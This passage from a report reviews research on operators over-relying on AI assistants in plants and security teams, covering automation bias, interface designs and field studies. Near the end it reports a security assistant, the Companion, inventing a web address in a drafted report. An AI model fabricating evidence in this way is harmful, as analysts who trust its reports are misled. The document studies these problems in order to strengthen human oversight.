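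People therefore seem to check readily for faults when an aid is silent if they know that it misses things. In a real plant, operators can hardly know this, because faults are so rare. In the earlier example, silence from a working assistant was less than 0.05 percentage points more reliable than silence from a broken one. That difference would change almost nobody's checking, even with a slope of 0.9.

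Schuler recruited 125 people for the main experiment and divided them equally among five versions of an aid, each with a different pattern of errors. Participants searched images for threats while doing a tracking task that required constant small corrections. The aid raised an alarm when it detected a threat, and participants could look at the images to check, but doing so took attention away from the tracking task.

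Participants learned from feedback after every trial and moved towards the strategy Schuler had calculated to be best. They adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence separately, according to how reliable each was. This fits the results of the drone study and supports the view that compliance and reliance are largely independent. Earlier experiments had conflicted on that point.

Schuler also examined whether telling people in advance how likely the aid is to be right helps them. One analysis covered groups of 20 people who received this information in different forms. Another experiment compared people with and without it, in groups of 26. People with the information adjusted slightly faster, but those without it also learned from experience. A supplier's accuracy figure may therefore influence operators less than their first few weeks with the product.

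In these studies, participants gave up some accuracy in finding threats to spend more time on the tracking task. This was a deliberate and sensible choice, because both tasks counted towards their score.

The encouraging part of these results depends on feedback after every trial, which operators may not get at work. If feedback is delayed or missing, operators could end up checking their assistant only as much as a much more reliable one would need.

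### Reliance that builds up over many alerts

A single session can miss effects that take weeks to develop. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials in which people made decisions with help from an algorithm, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

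Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects. In an invented example, operators without an assistant find the right cause of a fault in 70 per cent of cases, and operators using one for the first time find it in 80 per cent. After three months of daily use, operators have stopped checking and find it in only 72 per cent. If the assistant then breaks down, the figure falls to 64 per cent.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
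|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | 80 − 70 = +10 points |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | 72 − 80 = −8 points |
| Global | Long use against no use | 72 − 70 = +2 points |
| Skilling | Loss of the assistant after long use against no use | 64 − 70 = −6 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, a one-day trial would show a gain of 10 points, and the assistant would look excellent. A three-month trial with separate groups would show a gain of 2 points, and a company might conclude that the assistant is nearly useless even though its advice is good. The problem is that operators have stopped checking the advice, which needs a different remedy from bad advice. Neither trial would show that operators have become worse at working alone.

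The formaldehyde experiment resembles the one-day trial. Each participant in the AI group used the assistant for less than an hour, so the faster recovery is essentially an immediate effect. It provides little evidence of how the same people would perform after a year of night shifts, or how well they would run the plant if the assistant went down.

Some trials show the algorithm's advice for a random selection of each person's cases and hide it for the rest. Each person serves as their own comparison, but their experience with one set of cases affects how they handle the other. If people lose practice while they use the assistant, they also do worse on the cases without it, which makes the assistant look better than it is. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased estimates when automation bias grows, when people tire of alerts, or when they gradually learn how far to trust the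 algorithm.

They propose a trial in which some people always have the assistant, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. In the security study, for instance, some participants could have first used the AI tool at the fiftieth alert. If they accepted fewer recommendations at that point than people who had used the tool from the start, the difference would come from repeated use, since everyone would be looking at the same alert. The performance of people who stopped using the tool would show whether their own skill had suffered.

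Spreading the same number of people over more groups makes the estimates less precise, which is an obstacle when experienced operators are hard to recruit. A parallel trial with one assisted and one unassisted group can measure the overall effect more efficiently, but it cannot split that effect into its parts.

The method also makes assumptions that a control room may not meet. Wang and Baiocchi assume that one person's use of the algorithm doesn't affect another person's decisions, but operators on the same shift talk to each other and copy each other's habits. Plants could reduce this problem by assigning whole shifts or sites to each arm of the trial, though they would then need many more people. The method also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout. AWS added new ways of presenting conclusions to Ops Agent in August and November 2026, so the assistant would have changed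 during a six-month trial of that product.

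## Interface experiments: asking a question instead of giving an answer

The formaldehyde experiment gave participants almost no wrong advice, so it couldn't show which screens help people catch errors. Interface experiments are better suited to this because researchers deliberately make some of the advice wrong and vary how the screen presents it. Operators are hard to recruit, so most of these experiments use members of the public and everyday subjects such as food or news. Their results may not fully apply to trained operators.

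The earlier example of the methanol tank's stuck flow meter is useful for comparing the designs. Suppose the meter reads 0.2 cubic metres an hour and the assistant wrongly concludes that the nitrogen supply has failed. The pump is running, yet the tank pressure has been steady for three minutes, which would be very unlikely without nitrogen. Five interfaces could present the flagged reading like this:

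| Interface | What the operator sees | Reasoning behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | "The primary nitrogen supply has failed. Switch to the backup." | It is the quickest to read and act on. |
| Answer with an explanation or confidence figure | The same answer, plus "Flow is 0.2 with the controller in automatic. Confidence 88%." | The operator can reject a bad reason or check a doubtful answer. |
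| Operator's judgement first | "Nitrogen flow is low. Enter the cause you suspect." The answer comes afterwards. | The answer can't influence the operator's first idea. |
| Evidence for and against | Failed supply: low flow for, steady pressure against. Faulty meter: both readings for. | The operator compares causes instead of approving one. |
| Question | "Flow has read 0.2 for three minutes. What has the tank pressure done in that time?" | The operator looks at the decisive reading and draws the conclusion. |

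### Answers and explanations

Some evidence against giving operators a bare answer comes from pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 per cent did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake.

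Adding reasons to an AI's answer does not necessarily help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested people on tutoring decisions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its label were also wrong 66 per cent of the time in one group and 76 per cent in another. People without any AI suggestions did significantly better. Written reasoning increased over-reliance (p = 0.004), while highlighting within the text made no significant difference.

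This may be because people treat an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content. In the tank example, examining it might not help either. The explanation correctly states that the flow reading is 0.2 and the controller is in automatic, but it leaves out the pressure.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people recruited online to judge eight factual claims. For each claim, one screen showed participants an AI verdict, a certainty figure and two evidence documents they could click to open. Participants then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

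People used 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. Written explanations didn't significantly change either figure, but they reduced how much people read. Without an explanation, 83 per cent of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who had one. Even the lower figures exceed the 10 to 28 per cent of people who clicked on links to outside sources in earlier studies.

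This is a reason to put the pressure curve beside the suggested cause rather than behind a button. But the experiment probably overstates the design's benefit, because its error rate was even higher than the drone study's and choosing "more research" had no downside for participants.

### Confidence figures

A confidence figure could help an operator decide which answers to check. Participants in the fact-checking experiment used 63 per cent of the verdicts with high certainty but only 47 per cent of those with low certainty. However, a figure is useful only if it is accurate and people understand it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that reliable figures are harder to compute for large language models than for older predictive software. The figures can also be confusing. One verdict in the fact-checking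 experiment was "False" with 31 per cent certainty, which a reader could easily take to mean that the claim was probably true.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a remedy for security alerts. They first calibrate the figure, so that about one in five of the alerts marked 20 per cent is a real attack. The interface then compares it with a threshold that depends on the cost of each mistake:

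threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alert should be investigated when the probability of an attack is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. An analyst who sees "12 per cent" might close the alert because the number looks small, even though it is above the threshold. The proposed screen therefore shows a recommendation to "escalate" or "close" beside the probability, and labels uncertain cases.

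In the January 2026 test, Chowdhury and Tanvir used a simulated analyst, with recorded network traffic, two detection models and a fixed rule for each display. The simulated analyst escalated at a threshold of 50 per cent with a basic display, 70 per cent with a misleading one and 9 per cent with the proposed one. With the first model, it missed 23,693 attacks using the basic display, 32,490 using the misleading one and 2,286 using the proposed one. Lowering the threshold can only reduce misses, so the result follows largely from the assumptions and doesn't show that a real analyst would behave this way. With the second model, the supposedly misleading display had a slightly lower total cost than the basic one.

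The uncertainty label had no effect on these results. It required the simulated analyst to escalate any alert between 45 and 55 per cent, but all of those were already above the 9 per cent threshold. A planned study with 25 students and 15 practitioners could test whether such a label would help people.

The remedy would also take a lot of work. With the first model, the proposed display led to 28,844 more escalations than the basic one, which would take about 2,400 hours at five minutes each. Most of these extra escalations were real attacks, because attacks are common in the test data. On a network where attacks are rare, the model would need recalibrating, or the figures would overstate the risk.

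Calibration would not solve the problem in the tank example either. An assistant may be right 88 per cent of the time when it reports 88 per cent confidence and still be wrong whenever a meter sticks, because it computes its confidence from the same faulty reading.

### Making the operator answer first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to writing with AI. Doctors, for instance, may have to name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the standard experiment with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

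In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong in a quarter of the cases, always because it failed to recognise the main ingredient. Workers could therefore catch the mistake by looking carefully at the photograph. The ingredient the AI missed resembles the missing pressure reading at the tank.

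Some participants worked without the AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation, in some cases with a confidence figure. The rest used one of three forcing designs. In the first, they had to click a button to see the advice. In the second, they made their own choice and could revise it after seeing the advice. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while seeing a message that the AI was processing the image.

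| Result | No AI | Advice with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better in those cases. Across all cases, accuracy was about the same with the forcing designs as with immediate explanations. This implies that when the AI was right, people with a forcing design were slightly less accurate than people with immediate explanations, at roughly 67 per cent against 72 per cent. Forcing could still be worthwhile in a plant if following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

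The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but fewer than about 50 people used each one, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It therefore gives little reason to prefer a compulsory first answer to a plain delay. A first answer does have the advantage of recording what the operator thought before the assistant replied.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Across the experiment, those who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chooses an interface by asking operators which they prefer may therefore pick the one with which they catch fewer errors.

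Forcing also depends on people being willing to think. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, both high and low scorers found the right ingredient more often with forcing. On the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, high scorers improved from 2 to 11 per cent, while the low scorers' rise from 3 to 6 per cent could be due to chance.

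*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) supports part of this, reporting that a 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues found a similar effect of need for cognition. Participants engaged with the cognitive forcing when they felt able to work out the answer, and otherwise relied on the AI. If operators behave the same way, asking for their judgement first will work best on familiar faults. On an unfamiliar one, they may type a guess such as "supply failure?" to get past the box, then accept whatever the assistant proposes.

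### Evidence for and against several causes

An AI assistant's explanations usually support one answer. Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The software need not recommend anything. It may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person decides which hypotheses to examine and can ask for the evidence for and against each, or for what favours one over another. An operator at the tank could therefore request the evidence for a faulty meter even if the assistant rated a failed supply as more likely.

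One way to measure such evidence is the "weight of evidence". *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) uses it in a tool that shows which features of a skin image count for and against each diagnosis. In its usual form, the weight is:

weight of evidence = log [ P(reading | this cause) / P(reading | not this cause) ]

A positive weight supports the cause, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose a low flow reading has a probability of 0.95 if the supply has failed and 0.05 if it hasn't. Its weight is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, or +2.9. If three minutes of steady pressure has a probability of 0.02 after a supply failure and 0.9 otherwise, its weight is −3.8. The total is −0.9, so together the two readings count against a failed supply. Adding the weights is valid only if the readings are independent once we know whether the supply has failed. Showing both weights on the screen makes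 it easy to see the conflict between the readings, which a single confidence figure can hide.

Two experiments on evaluative AI reached different conclusions about whether it helps. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared it with ordinary recommendations and with explanations that had no recommendation. People who saw evidence for and against a hypothesis made better decisions than both other groups, and over-relied on the AI significantly less than people who saw recommendations. The study measured decision quality by the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of a wrong cause scores 0.81, and someone who is 60 per cent sure scores 0.36. People therefore score better if they are less certain when the AI misleads them. This matters at the tank because a doubtful operator is more likely to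 check the pressure before switching supplies.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and its participants made little use of the evidence. The most likely explanation for the two studies' different results is that evidence helps only people who read it, and a balanced table is easier to skip than a compulsory question. The studies also differed in several other ways, so a third experiment that recorded what people opened would help test this explanation.

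Even a correctly read table is less useful when it omits the true cause, as the simulator's list omitted a faulty flow meter. If the assistant displayed evidence for a failed valve and a failed supply, the low flow would fit both and the steady pressure would fit neither. A careful operator might conclude that the list was incomplete, but a hurried one would probably choose the cause with the higher total.

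### Questions that leave the conclusion to the operator

*Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes questions that help an AI find out what the user wants from questions that prompt the user to reason about its answer. At the tank, "Has anyone shut the nitrogen line?" is closer to the first kind, because it gives the assistant a missing fact. The software already has the answer to "What has the pressure done since then?" on record, so the only purpose of asking is to get the operator to look at it.

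*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experiment on questions that prompt reasoning. It tested "AI-framed questioning", which turns information behind an AI's classification into a question. The 204 participants judged whether statements on divisive social subjects were logically valid. Those who received questions recognised flawed statements significantly better than those who received either causal explanations or no feedback.

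The AI in this experiment was always correct, so every question directed people towards a real flaw. This limits what the experiment shows about oversight. If an assistant at the tank bases its question on a mistaken diagnosis, it might ask "How much nitrogen is left in the primary supply?", and the operator would spend time on the wrong equipment. The experiment shows that a question can convey correct information better than a statement does, but it didn't test whether a question protects people from incorrect information.

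A designer could reduce this risk by having the assistant ask about the reading that best separates its favoured cause from the others, rather than about evidence for that cause. The designer could use the weights of evidence to find that reading. For example, steady pressure has a strong negative weight for a failed supply, so a question about pressure is useful whichever cause the assistant favours. This would still fail if the pressure sensor were also faulty.

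More recent studies provide little evidence on whether questions improve decisions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several interfaces for high-stakes decisions, people trusted the AI less after it asked them reflective questions (p = 0.032). They also found the system less complex (p = 0.008), perhaps because the questions showed them what to consider. Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the AI too much. Also, a study that collects many ratings of many interfaces will produce a few low p-values by chance.

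*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they discussed news stories with an AI. Those whose conversations contained more guided questions were better at spotting false stories before the AI helped them (a correlation of 0.46), while those whose AI tended to give away the answer at the start were worse (−0.31). These figures appear to cover only about 48 people, and they can't establish which came first, since people who are already good at judging news may have conversations that leave more room for questions. Overall, the study found that the dialogues built no lasting skill at telling true stories from false ones.

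### When a question does harm

The most detailed evidence on how questions go wrong comes from engineering design. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 mechanical designers. Each had to produce a bracket for a ship's engine, using a tool that generates parts from a description of the forces on them. Five worked without support. The others heard a voice agent that they believed was an AI, although a person was typing its messages. For five of them the agent only asked questions, for five it also offered planning aids and suggestions, and for the last five outside experts controlled it as they saw fit.

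Reviewers gave each finished bracket up to five points. The question group averaged 4.0, the planning group 3.2 and the expert group 3.4, while all five unsupported designers scored 1. Groups of five are too small to rank the kinds of support, but the gap between supported and unsupported designers is large. One designer, when asked why the software might have produced such odd shapes, looked again, realised that the forces were on the wrong side and corrected them.

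The same agent also led one designer to change a correct load to an incorrect one. It asked what would happen if the loads "were set up incorrectly", and the designer took this as a sign that something was wrong. An earlier question had helped the same designer by asking which side of the bracket held the weight of the engine. Unlike the later question, which only raised a doubt, it had an answer that the designer could work out from the task.

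Another designer had put a force and a fixed support on the same surface, where they cancelled each other out. When the agent asked why, the designer explained the reasoning, became more convinced by their own explanation and left the mistake in place. Asking an operator "Why do you think the supply has failed?" carries the same risk, because the operator can answer fluently without looking at any new readings.

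Telling people directly did not always work either. Two designers in the planning group kept faulty loads even after the agent pointed out the problem and suggested a correction. On this evidence, a plant would do better to have its assistant ask about a specific reading than express general doubt or invite the operator to defend a view. That conclusion rests on a handful of cases, though, and the person behind the agent could see which settings were wrong, an advantage an assistant would lack if it had misdiagnosed the tank.

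### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two proposals for building this kind of resistance into a system, neither of which has test results. One is a reflection machine, a separate tool that asks the operator questions about the assistant's answer, such as why the assistant gave it, what else could explain the readings or what the assistant may have overlooked. The idea comes from research on medical decisions. Before the switch to the backup supply, a reflection machine might require the operator to say which reading would look different if the supply were working.

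They argue that such a tool carries less risk of automation bias than an ordinary assistant because it asks questions instead of stating facts. But in the design study, the question-only agent asked 118 questions, and after 11 of them the designer thought for a while and replied with something like "Yeah, you are right", although the agent had not claimed anything. People seem to hear a question from a knowledgeable system as a hint, so a badly chosen question can mislead them much as a wrong answer would.

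A defeater is a signal that gives the operator a reason to doubt the assistant's output. An undercutting defeater challenges the data, such as "This flow meter has sent exactly the same value for three minutes." A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as "Pressure is steady, which is unusual after a supply failure." A defeater is quicker to use than a reflection machine because it gives the operator specific information. But it works only if the software has contrary evidence and can identify it as such.

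Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters the better choice against automation bias, but their account of the bias suggests that this depends on the operator. They call the bias "weak" when people follow the system without looking at contrary evidence they could easily check, and "strong" when people know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. A message about the steady pressure should help an operator who hasn't looked at it. An operator who has seen the pressure and still trusts the assistant may need a reason to trust it less, such as the message about the stuck meter. Jovchevski and colleagues would probably answer that any system that displays its own weaknesses loses some authority, which is plausible but untested here.

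They accept that reflection machines don't suit decisions that people must make in seconds. They also accept that operators may learn to satisfy a compulsory prompt without thinking, and that too many defeaters could overload operators or lead them to ignore the prompts. As a partial remedy, they suggest follow-up questions that are hard to predict and based on what the operator wrote. These would make empty answers harder to give but would lengthen each exchange.

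### The cost in time, and what happens after the hundredth prompt

Few of these experiments measured time in a way that a control room could use, and only one of them tested people who were operating equipment:

| Interface | Participants | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | Pilots in a simulated engine fire; people making tutoring decisions | None added |
| Explanation with evidence on screen | Online participants checking facts | Reading time, with a limit of five minutes a claim |
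| Calibrated confidence with a low threshold | None; simulated security analysts | 28,844 more escalations with one model |
| Cognitive forcing | Online workers choosing ingredients | 30 seconds a case in the waiting design |
| Evidence for and against | People in two behavioural experiments, not control-room staff | About the same as a recommendation, in the study that found a benefit |
| Reflective questions | Trained mechanical designers | Sessions averaged 56 minutes, against 59 without support |

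The total time added by a 30-second delay depends on the number of flags. In the earlier example, the assistant with the middle threshold raised 105 flags a day, so waiting before each one would take almost 53 minutes a day. With the strict threshold and 14 flags, it would take 7 minutes. A plant could also reserve the delay for suggestions that lead to a costly action, such as switching the nitrogen supply. During a real supply failure, though, the delay would add 30 seconds to the two minutes that the switch takes.

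The design sessions show that questions don't have to slow work down overall, perhaps because they prevent wasted effort. But those designers had an hour for one task, whereas in an alarm flood, any exchange with the assistant takes attention away from other alarms.

de Jong's position paper of September 2026 raises a problem that none of these single-session experiments could detect. Someone who sees the same prompt every day may learn to answer it automatically, just as people learn to dismiss repeated warnings. The tank operator types "pressure steady" because that was the right answer on the previous forty occasions. The log would show a completed check each time, including on the day when the pressure was falling.

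Prompts could also weaken the habit they are meant to support. An operator who is prompted to compare flow with pressure may stop doing so unprompted, and would then be worse off if the plant changed or removed the software. De Jong offers no new data on either effect, and regular practice at comparing readings could instead build a lasting habit. De Jong also warns that experienced professionals may find the prompts tedious, and that companies under pressure to work quickly may choose a product without them.

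The staggered trial that Wang and Baiocchi proposed for AI advice could test both effects. If researchers occasionally planted a stuck meter, they could compare how often each group opened the pressure curve while it had the prompts and after it lost them.

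## Field studies and interviews: assistants in refineries, water control rooms and security teams

Researchers running an experiment know which advice was wrong because they planted it, but in a working control room nobody knows at the time, and sometimes nobody finds out later. Field studies can show how operators use an assistant over months, when the consequences are real and they can ignore it if they find it useless. A refinery pilot in Texas and an alarm project in the British water industry have so far produced only headline figures. The evidence from security teams is much fuller, partly because their assistants keep a record of every exchange.

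### Five forecasts at Port Arthur

TotalEnergies' refinery at Port Arthur has a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy leftover oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. Power fluctuations disrupted the unit's steam supply, and pressure disturbances tripped a compressor and forced shutdowns. Operators could protect the compressor by switching off less important equipment, but they usually had too little time.

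Honeywell, the automation supplier, installed software called Experion Operations Assistant to forecast these disturbances. Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports a talk by Frederic Robert, a senior engineer at TotalEnergies. The software predicted five pressure dips an average of 12 minutes ahead, and operators used the time to shed load and keep the compressor running. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025) relays Honeywell's account, which gives the same figures but describes the 12 minutes as the time before an alarm and the results as preliminary.

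Twelve minutes is a useful amount of time, and it falls within the project's target of 10 to 15. But five correct forecasts are only part of what a buyer would need to know:

| Missing information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Forecasts that no dip followed | With 5 of these, half of all forecasts were right; with 45, one in ten was. |
| Dips that the software did not forecast | It may have caught 5 out of 5, or 5 out of 20. |
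| The five separate warning times | Warnings of 3, 5, 12, 18 and 22 minutes also average 12, but two of them leave little time to act. |
| What operators did after each forecast | The compressor might have survived some dips without any action. |
| Shutdowns in a similar period without the software | A steadier power supply could also have reduced them. |
| The length of the pilot | Five dips in a month and five in a year are very different workloads. |

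Neither account includes any of this information. Even if the software caught every dip, there were only five, and a system that detects 55 per cent of dips would catch five in a row about one time in twenty.

Operators' responses also make the forecasts harder to score. If operators shed load after a warning and the steam pressure then holds, a correct forecast looks like a false alarm. Honeywell could avoid this by first running the software for a few months with nobody acting on its output, and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

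The other results have even less evidence behind them. The software correctly forecast a "spalling" event, in which staff use steam to blast coke out of the heating coils, but the pilot included only one. Robert also said that 15 to 25 minutes' warning could improve the steam forecasts, which suggests that 12 minutes was workable but tight. TotalEnergies expanded its use of the software in November 2025, before it had finished evaluating the pilot, so the expansion shows the company's confidence but isn't further evidence of the software's performance.

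### Fewer alarms in the water industry

At water companies, by contrast, operators already receive more alarms than they can handle. *Reducing alarm overload in water networks with AI and machine learning*, by the software company Softwire, describes the control room at Northumbrian Water, which serves 2.7 million people. Each operator deals with about 45 alarms an hour, with peaks of 200, although the recommended number is 30. A peak of 200 an hour averages about 33 every ten minutes, more than three times the rate in exida's example of an alarm flood.

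Softwire and Northumbrian Water are developing Smart Alarm Management, which groups alarms that seem to share a cause, ranks the groups and recommends what to do. Twenty alarms from one burst pipe might appear as a single item with its history attached. Northumbrian Water leads the project, which also includes two other water companies and an engineering users' association. Northumbrian Water received £1.6 million for the project from a fund run by Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales.

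In a proof of concept on Northumbrian Water's data, grouping cut the number of alarms by 75 per cent. If the reduction were the same at all times, an operator would see about 11 items in an ordinary hour and 50 in the worst hour, so the peaks would still exceed the recommended limit.

The 75 per cent figure measures how much the software combined, but not whether the combined alarms had the same cause. Suppose a main bursts and an unrelated pump fails nearby. If the software puts both sets of alarms under "burst main", the count falls, and an operator who sends a crew to the main may think that deals with all of them. To test for this, the project could have experienced operators sort a sample of past alarms by cause, without seeing the software's groups, and then count how often the software merged separate faults.

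The full system has no results yet. According to Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones*, published in November 2026, the technical team has finished its designs and a plan for developing the AI. Another group is writing alarm management guidelines based on oil and gas industry standards. These guidelines may be as valuable as the software, given how much alarm prioritisation helped in the formaldehyde experiment.

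### Ten months of questions at a security company

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied security operations centre (SOC) analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' networks around the clock. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 volunteers entered 3,090 usable queries into GPT-4 during their ordinary work. The model had no access to the internet or eSentire's systems, so analysts had to paste in whatever they wanted to ask about, but company rules barred them from pasting confidential data.

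Most queries were requests for help with reading or writing. About 31 per cent were about computer commands, often to have one found during an investigation explained. Another 22 per cent were requests to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11 per cent were about scripts and search patterns. Only about 4 per cent were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Of the 950 queries about commands, 3 per cent were requests for a verdict, and these came from just seven people.

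Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to understand evidence and made the decisions themselves. The wording of the queries supports this, but GPT-4's answers could include verdicts that analysts hadn't requested. When asked what a command did, GPT-4 often also inferred the command's purpose, pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. An analyst who reads that a command is trying to log in without a password has little left to decide. The researchers classified the questions but not the answers, so the study doesn't show how often answers included verdicts or whether analysts agreed with them.

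The set-up may also have discouraged analysts from asking for verdicts. A model given one pasted command and none of the surrounding records has little basis for judging an alert, and experienced analysts would know that. Newer assistants collect the records themselves, which removes this reason for not asking.

Over the ten months, analysts went from sending fewer than 10 queries a day in the first summer to more than 30 by January and February 2024, and the number using the model in a given month rose from 4 to 25. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 used the model only lightly. Thirteen people stopped within a month or two, one of them after two wrong answers in a row and another right after the model refused a request. Two others kept using it for months after seeing apparent errors.

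These figures describe demand for the tool. They can't show whether analysts became faster or more accurate, because the researchers had no data on either and did not measure the accuracy of GPT-4's answers. But field evidence like this is scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 works and places the study in its top tier, which is for evidence from production or the field. Only a small subset of the core research it reviews is in that tier.

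### A companion inside a university security team

An assistant that gathers evidence and proposes a verdict is a harder test of whether analysts keep their own judgement. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for the security team of a large American university. Two doctoral students worked on the team as analysts for about 14 months and designed the assistant, called the Companion, around their work there. Other experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months.

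An analyst gives the Companion a ticket number, which identifies the team's record of an investigation. The software looks up the reputation of the outside address, finds the internal machine that contacted it and traces the machine to its owner. It then drafts a report with the evidence, a verdict and a recommended action. It can read the team's systems but not change them, and the analyst files the final report under their own name.

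The researchers compared the draft with the filed report for 108 tickets. Analysts used some or all of the text on 91 per cent of them, but kept the verdict on 67 per cent and the recommendation on 69 per cent. On 34 tickets they deleted the recommended action and filed a report without one, usually keeping most of the evidence. They seem to have treated collecting evidence and judging it as separate jobs, and to have been much more willing to leave the collecting to the assistant.

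The changes to the verdicts went mostly in one direction:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | not possible | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | not possible |

Many of the downgrades depended on analysts' local knowledge. Fifteen of the 26 "uncertain" tickets that analysts closed as harmless involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks odd in isolation but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. In another case, the Companion wrongly treated a malware sample mentioned in an alert's background notes as something found on the machine, and the analyst rejected the verdict.

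The top row matters most for omission errors, but it is harder to interpret. Analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's "harmless" verdicts, which may all have been correct. If one in a hundred such verdicts were wrong, a set of 38 would contain no mistakes about two times in three, so analysts who approved every one unread would probably have produced the same row. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, but Banstola and colleagues suggest doing so as a next step.

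Analysts added their own screenshots to 51 of the 108 reports, which suggests that they had opened at least one source themselves, and on 12 tickets they filled gaps in the evidence by hand. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the Companion had invented it. But analysts sent follow-up messages on only 17 tickets. On the rest, they started the investigation, waited, and then either used the draft or did not.

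#### What changed with use

The Companion handled 1.4 per cent of the team's tickets in its first four weeks and 47.9 per cent in the last four. Banstola and colleagues attribute much of the rise to a change they made in late May. The early drafts described the results of each look-up in words, and analysts didn't trust them. One insisted on repeating every look-up by hand. The researchers then added a separate program that took a screenshot of the source's web page during each look-up. The language model could make up text but not these screenshots, so analysts could use them to check its claims at a glance.

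Only three tickets predate the change, so a before-and-after comparison is weak. But the explanation fits both the fact-checking experiment and the theory that whether people check depends on how much effort checking takes.

A screenshot proves what a source returned, but not that the Companion queried the right source. A genuine photograph of the methanol tank's stuck flow meter would be just as misleading as the number.

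Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's instructions to match their own routines and preferred layout. After they did, the median similarity between draft and final report was 98.2 per cent, compared with 69.8 per cent under the original instructions. (A report written from scratch scores about 50, since it describes the same incident.) Banstola and colleagues interpret this as growing comfort with the system. But part of the rise must come from formatting, because a draft in the analyst's own format needs less editing whether or not the analyst trusts it. The similarity score also doesn't measure how far the analyst and the assistant become less independent as checkers. An assistant that follows one analyst's routine will tend to skip whatever that analyst skips.

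The three main users took a median of about 8, 10 and 21 minutes to close a ticket with the Companion. The researchers estimate that it saved 30 to 50 per cent of the time, which is plausible but rough because they relied on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took before. The slowest analyst's measured time falls within the range that analyst had given for complex tickets done by hand.

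Near the end of the study, one of the main users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That may only mean that it was convenient. But someone who always works with an assistant gets no practice working without one, and the study was too short to measure any loss of skill. It had just six participants, three of whom handled 100 of the 108 tickets, and the people evaluating the Companion had built it.

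The study's conditions favoured careful use of the software. Managers had picked experienced analysts so that fewer errors would slip through, and the researchers had told the analysts to treat the output as support for their own decisions. The team had not officially adopted the software, so the analysts used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues wonder how trust would change if management approved it.

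### What security practitioners accept and refuse

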